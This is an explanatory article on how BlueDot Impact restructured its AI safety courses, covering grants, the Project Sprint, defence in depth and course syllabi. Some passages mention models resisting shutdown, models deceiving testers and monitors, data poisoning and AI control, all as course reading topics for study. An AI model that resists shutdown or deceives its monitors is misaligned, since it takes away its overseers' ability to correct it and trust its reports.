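The project write-ups in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) are on a similar scale. One reproduces a study in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. Another presents aegish, a tool that uses language models to block malicious commands before a computer runs them.

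Participants can apply for money to run their experiments. BlueDot had offered small project grants since April 2024, and BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes the terms for the Sprint. Most people can expect $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once they have promising results. The grants cover costs such as rented computing power and access to paid models, but not laptops, most software subscriptions or the participant's own time. Participants get written approval from BlueDot, pay the costs themselves and then claim the money back. BlueDot cannot send grants to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

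BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650 each, mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical research. BlueDot then opened the programme to events and other work and raised the maximum grant to $10,000. The maximum has since risen to $20,000, and BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 grants totalling $4.3 million. These figures cover much more than the Sprint, so they don't show how much its participants received.

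BlueDot Impact holds a demo day for the Sprint's top projects, where participants give talks of two or three minutes and then take questions in small groups. Much less is known about the Sprint's results than about those of the old project phase. The posts published on BlueDot's blog between April and November 2026 include no review of the Sprint, and the Sprint's course page gives no completion rate. A completion rate would also be hard to compare with the 50% from June 2024. That figure counted everyone on a course that began with two months of reading, whereas people apply to the Sprint because they already want to do a project.

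## From one long course to several shorter ones

BlueDot Impact first suggested separating the projects from the readings in September 2024, when it published a proposal to break up its alignment and governance courses. At the time, each course lasted 13 weeks, with four on introductory material, four on the course's own subject and five on projects. BlueDot estimated that almost two-thirds of the content was the same in both courses, and some people who took both complained about the repetition.

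Measured by weeks alone, the overlap is 9 out of 13, or 69%. That figure is probably too high for the alignment course, whose participants were already studying RLHF in week 3 and scalable oversight in week 4. BlueDot expected a shared introduction to replace only the first two or three taught sessions, and acknowledged that the exact overlap was debatable.

### The case for splitting the courses

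The repetition also made work for staff. The idea for the split came up when a staff member began designing a course on AI regulation and realised they would have to rewrite the same introductory sessions again.

BlueDot's other reasons were mostly about losing applicants and participants. New rounds began every three or four months, and applicants could lose interest while they waited. Only about half of those who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied. Others who had run BlueDot's courses found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones. A long course also left more time for a job or an emergency to get in the way, and anyone who had to stop halfway would later have to repeat several weeks of material. BlueDot also thought its selection criteria picked good people but missed others, and that it could judge borderline applicants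 better after seeing how they handled the first few sessions.

It therefore proposed a self-paced introduction to transformative AI that anyone could start at any time without applying. Participants would work through five sessions on how developers build AI systems, why they build them, the risks, the benefits and the main areas of AI safety. Whether they passed would depend on automatically graded exercises. They could then apply for a short course in alignment or governance and, if they wanted, for a separate project course.

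BlueDot knew of a couple of people already working in AI safety who had not applied because they didn't want to do a project, while some participants wanted to do more than one. A separate project course would suit both groups and let BlueDot try other formats, such as a hackathon. But fewer people might go on to do a project. BlueDot had received more and better projects when it made them more of an obligation, although it had changed much else at the same time. It called the expected benefits for projects "highly speculative".

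BlueDot also worried that an open course might bring in ten times as many students, some of whom would cheat on untimed tests, and that a certificate anyone could earn might make its other certificates look less impressive.

### The five-day courses and the end of the old website

BlueDot tried shorter courses within three months, though it did not follow the proposal closely. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* advertised a first run from 2 to 6 December 2024, at three hours a day. The five units in its *Intro to Transformative AI* are nearly the same as the five proposed sessions, but participants met in small groups led by an expert, so BlueDot still had to select them.

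The next week, BlueDot ran the AI Alignment Fast-Track for people with machine learning skills. Dewi Erwan (2024), in *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research*, offered 20 places and warned that the course was an experiment BlueDot might not repeat. But AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* listed a new round starting every week from 6 January to 24 February 2025.

Fast-Track participants read for two hours and discussed for an hour and a half each day. The week's total was 17.5 hours, slightly more than the 15 or so that BlueDot advertised. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, the five units covered losing control of AI, why alignment is difficult, using AI to align AI, how AI systems "think", and ways to contribute. Robustness and technical governance no longer had their own sessions.

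The Fast-Track cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant. The January 2022 round had cost about £440 per student for a much longer course, so shortening the course apparently did not make it cheaper. (BlueDot may have copied the £600 from its page for the full course, since much of the surrounding text is standard.)

The last clearly documented full round of the alignment course began in October 2024 and would have finished around January 2025. A March 2025 list of acceptance rates still includes the 12-week alignment course among BlueDot's recent courses, so a later round is possible, but there is no other sign of one.

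BlueDot also tried a separate format for projects, a five-day *Writing Intensive* in which participants turned what they had learned on a course into a published article.

The self-paced introduction was much smaller than BlueDot had proposed. *The Future of AI Course* describes a free two-hour course for people with no technical background, with interactive demonstrations of how AI systems work. By August 2026, the course took about 90 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI*.

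In 2025 BlueDot Impact moved all its courses to one website and retired the AI Safety Fundamentals site. This happened after February, when the old site was still advertising the Fast-Track. BlueDot's engineers had been copying every change across several sites, and many students were taking courses in both AI safety and biosecurity. Past participants kept their course materials and certificates.

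### The 2025 plan

Later that year, BlueDot Impact announced that it would build a new set of courses. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, prompted the change. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot reviewed its existing courses and decided they were not comprehensive enough for the pace of progress it now expected.

BlueDot then interviewed more than 50 AI safety experts, who disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about malicious users tended to favour government control over the training and release of AI, while those most worried about a few people gaining too much power preferred to let many groups develop AI and to make society better able to withstand attacks.

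BlueDot settled on defence in depth, which means relying on several independent safeguards so that the failure of one is not a disaster. Nuclear reactors, for example, have backup cooling systems as well as containment vessels. BlueDot sorted work on AI safety into five layers:

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe actors from building dangerous AI | Treaties, regulation, control of computing power |
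| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, interpretability, audits |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous systems under control | Alignment, AI control, defences against jailbreaks |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response |
| Adapt | Manage social change and spread the benefits | Economic policy, new forms of governance |

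This approach is appealing because the chance of a threat getting past every safeguard could be very small. For example, if each of five safeguards missed one threat in ten, and they failed independently, only one threat in 100,000 would get past all five. But BlueDot assumes that its layers are independent without arguing for it. A model that can deceive the people testing it may also be able to deceive the people monitoring it after release, in which case "detect" and "constrain" would fail together.

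BlueDot had reason to offer broader courses even if the arithmetic was wrong. It wanted to train treaty negotiators, cybersecurity specialists and economists as well as alignment researchers, and the old alignment course did not suit most of them.

BlueDot planned three levels of courses. The starter course was The Future of AI, followed by four foundational tracks: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety. The third level would be advanced courses, on subjects chosen by the specialists BlueDot was hiring. BlueDot expected to launch the foundational courses in late 2025 and the rest over the following year.

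Three of the four tracks were running by November 2026, when BlueDot Impact listed AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and Frontier AI Governance (the renamed governance course). Defensive Engineering was not on that list or in the catalogue BlueDot published in July 2026, so BlueDot either dropped it or never launched it. The biosecurity course, which was not one of the four tracks, covers some of the same material. It is open to engineers with no background in biology and includes defences against AI-enabled attacks.

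None of the online courses carries the label "advanced". The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, the separate project course, comes closest.

### AGI Strategy

BlueDot was taking applications for its AGI Strategy course by September 2025, and most people now start with it. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes a free 25-hour course that participants can take in five days or over five weeks. For each unit they do three hours of reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour call led by an AI safety expert. They need no technical background.

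BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* outlines an earlier version of the course. Participants began by imagining a good future with AI and looking at the race to build AGI. One reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* argues that it is practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically. The second unit covered what drives AI progress and whether it could speed up sharply once AI does the research. In the third, participants compared ways AI could cause harm and chose one to study from power concentration, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

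Unit 4 covered defence in depth, but with three layers instead of five. For "prevent", BlueDot Impact assigned an open letter calling for an international AI treaty and a chapter from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of building AGI. For "constrain", participants read an introduction to AI control, a guide to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and Jones's *What is AI Alignment?* The only core reading for "withstand" was an essay on speeding up defensive technology. There was no separate part for "detect" or "adapt", although the optional readings covered both. In the last unit, participants wrote a personal action plan.

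BlueDot has since rewritten the course. The version in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* must date from July 2026 or later, because the first unit includes a part on responding to that month's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unit 3 now has parts on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Unit 4 is now "Strategies for the AGI Transition" and covers pacing AI development and objections to the main strategy. Within about a year, the framework BlueDot had used to design all its courses had disappeared from the unit headings of the course most people take first.

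### Technical AI Safety

Technical AI Safety is the closest thing BlueDot now has to the old alignment course. It was running by late 2025, since one participant completed the six-week version that year, according to their summary, also titled *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* lists it as a 30-hour course, taken over six days or six weeks. Applicants should know roughly how language models are trained. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but does not require it.

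BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* outlines six units, beginning with the technical challenge itself. The second is about training safer models and opens with the data that models learn from, which had no session in the old course. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* cover removing dangerous material before training, as well as poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data. Participants then study RLHF and its problems, and finish with other safety techniques, including scalable oversight. By BlueDot's estimates, all this takes 3 hours and 25 minutes before the discussion, though it advertises two to three hours.

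Unit 3 covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Participants read about models that resist being shut down. One core text is about whether this resistance comes from self-preservation or from ambiguous instructions, which matters because clearer instructions could fix only the second. Participants also choose an AI company and study how it tests for safety. For Anthropic, the assigned readings are the company's scaling policy and its reports on two models from 2026, so BlueDot Impact must have updated the list since the course began.

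The fourth unit, on interpretability, begins with the arguments for and against it. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* include an interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and an article calling the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided. Participants then study methods such as probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether the model is making up a fact. The other readings cover monitoring a model's written reasoning and auditing models for hidden objectives.

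In unit 5, participants assume that some dangerous systems will exist anyway. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* cover AI control and filters that block harmful requests and answers. Participants then look at wider threats and read a text on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the last unit, they choose an area to work on and write a one-page plan.

*Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is one favourable account of the course, by a participant with a software engineering background who finished it. The interpretability unit led the writer to start a project on circuits. The writer also valued the group discussions, which brought out disagreements in the field and made it easier to keep up with the reading.

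### What happened to the old alignment sessions

Most of the subjects from the October 2024 course are still taught somewhere, but often in much less depth.

| Session in the old course | Where BlueDot covers it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI and the years ahead | AGI Strategy, mainly units 1 and 2 |
| What is AI alignment? | Technical AI Safety, unit 1; AGI Strategy, unit 4 |
| RLHF | One part of Technical AI Safety, unit 2 |
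| Scalable oversight | One core reading in Technical AI Safety, unit 2 |
| Robustness, unlearning and control | Control and filters in Technical AI Safety, unit 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Technical AI Safety, unit 4 |
| Technical governance | AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance; company policies in Technical AI Safety, unit 3 |
| Contributing to AI safety | The last unit of each course, then the Project Sprint |

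BlueDot Impact cut scalable oversight the most, from two weeks to a single introductory core reading. The texts on debate and weak-to-strong generalisation are now optional. Constitutional AI, a core reading in the last version of the old course, is also optional in the RLHF list. Unlearning has no core reading of its own in units 2 or 5, where one would expect it. BlueDot Impact also added a full unit on evaluations.

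Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours, about as much study time as the old course's learning phase. That phase lasted eight weeks, with two to three hours of reading and a 90-minute call each week, for a total of 28 to 36 hours. BlueDot removed the 20-hour project that followed it. Going by the lengths BlueDot lists, someone who takes AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the Project Sprint will spend 85 hours, compared with about 50 for the old course including its project.

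That person also has to apply three times. In its 2024 proposal, BlueDot said the application form was one of the things that put people off, and it wanted to open the first course to everyone. Now the only course open to everyone is the 90-minute one. AGI Strategy rejects more than half of its applicants, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*. The new structure does fix the problem of long commitments, since people can stop after five weeks with a certificate.

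### Local courses as an alternative

BlueDot became much more selective before it replaced the alignment course. In the January 2022 alignment round, 76% of applicants received offers. As of March 2025, BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to that course and 47% of applicants to the governance course.

These rates became part of an argument for local courses. When people in AI safety proposed running a course in their own city or university, others often told them to send everyone to BlueDot instead. In 2025, one organiser of local groups objected that BlueDot was bound to reject some promising people, and that others would miss a deadline and have to wait months. Local organisers could also try new teaching methods, introduce people to nearby employers and gain experience for larger projects. BlueDot itself had grown out of a local group in Cambridge.

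One researcher replied that people mostly recommended BlueDot's curriculum, which anyone can use, and questioned why newcomers would trust a local course more than a better-run one online. Another commenter doubted that local groups would produce as much good research for the money. Nobody in the discussion had figures to settle this. BlueDot's acceptance rates don't settle it either, because they don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done well.

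Erwan, BlueDot's co-founder, largely sided with the local organiser. He thought it was a mistake to avoid a problem because someone else was working on it, and pointed out that BlueDot was a team of six doing something quite narrow. He said he would welcome a rival because competition would push BlueDot to improve.

The case for local courses grew stronger when BlueDot stopped running the alignment course, because people who wanted eight weeks on alignment had to look elsewhere. TAISI, a group in Toronto, taught a near copy of the old syllabus in autumn 2025. Local groups offer some protection against a single provider dropping a subject for everyone at once, provided they don't all switch to the new courses too.

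BlueDot makes it easy for others to switch to its new courses. Under rules BlueDot Impact published in 2026, anyone can adapt its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans as long as they credit BlueDot and don't pass the course off as its own. Experienced facilitators can also be paid to run an official local cohort, but participants must pass BlueDot's usual selection. Dillan, in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, invited people to work through the new course independently after applying to BlueDot's own version.

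MAIA, the MIT group that still uses the AI Safety Fundamentals name, has stayed more independent and has its own syllabus. The spring 2026 version has separate weeks for outer and inner alignment, which BlueDot had combined in one session, and its governance week includes tort law and US export controls on China. MAIA does assign at least one BlueDot text, an introduction to scalable oversight.
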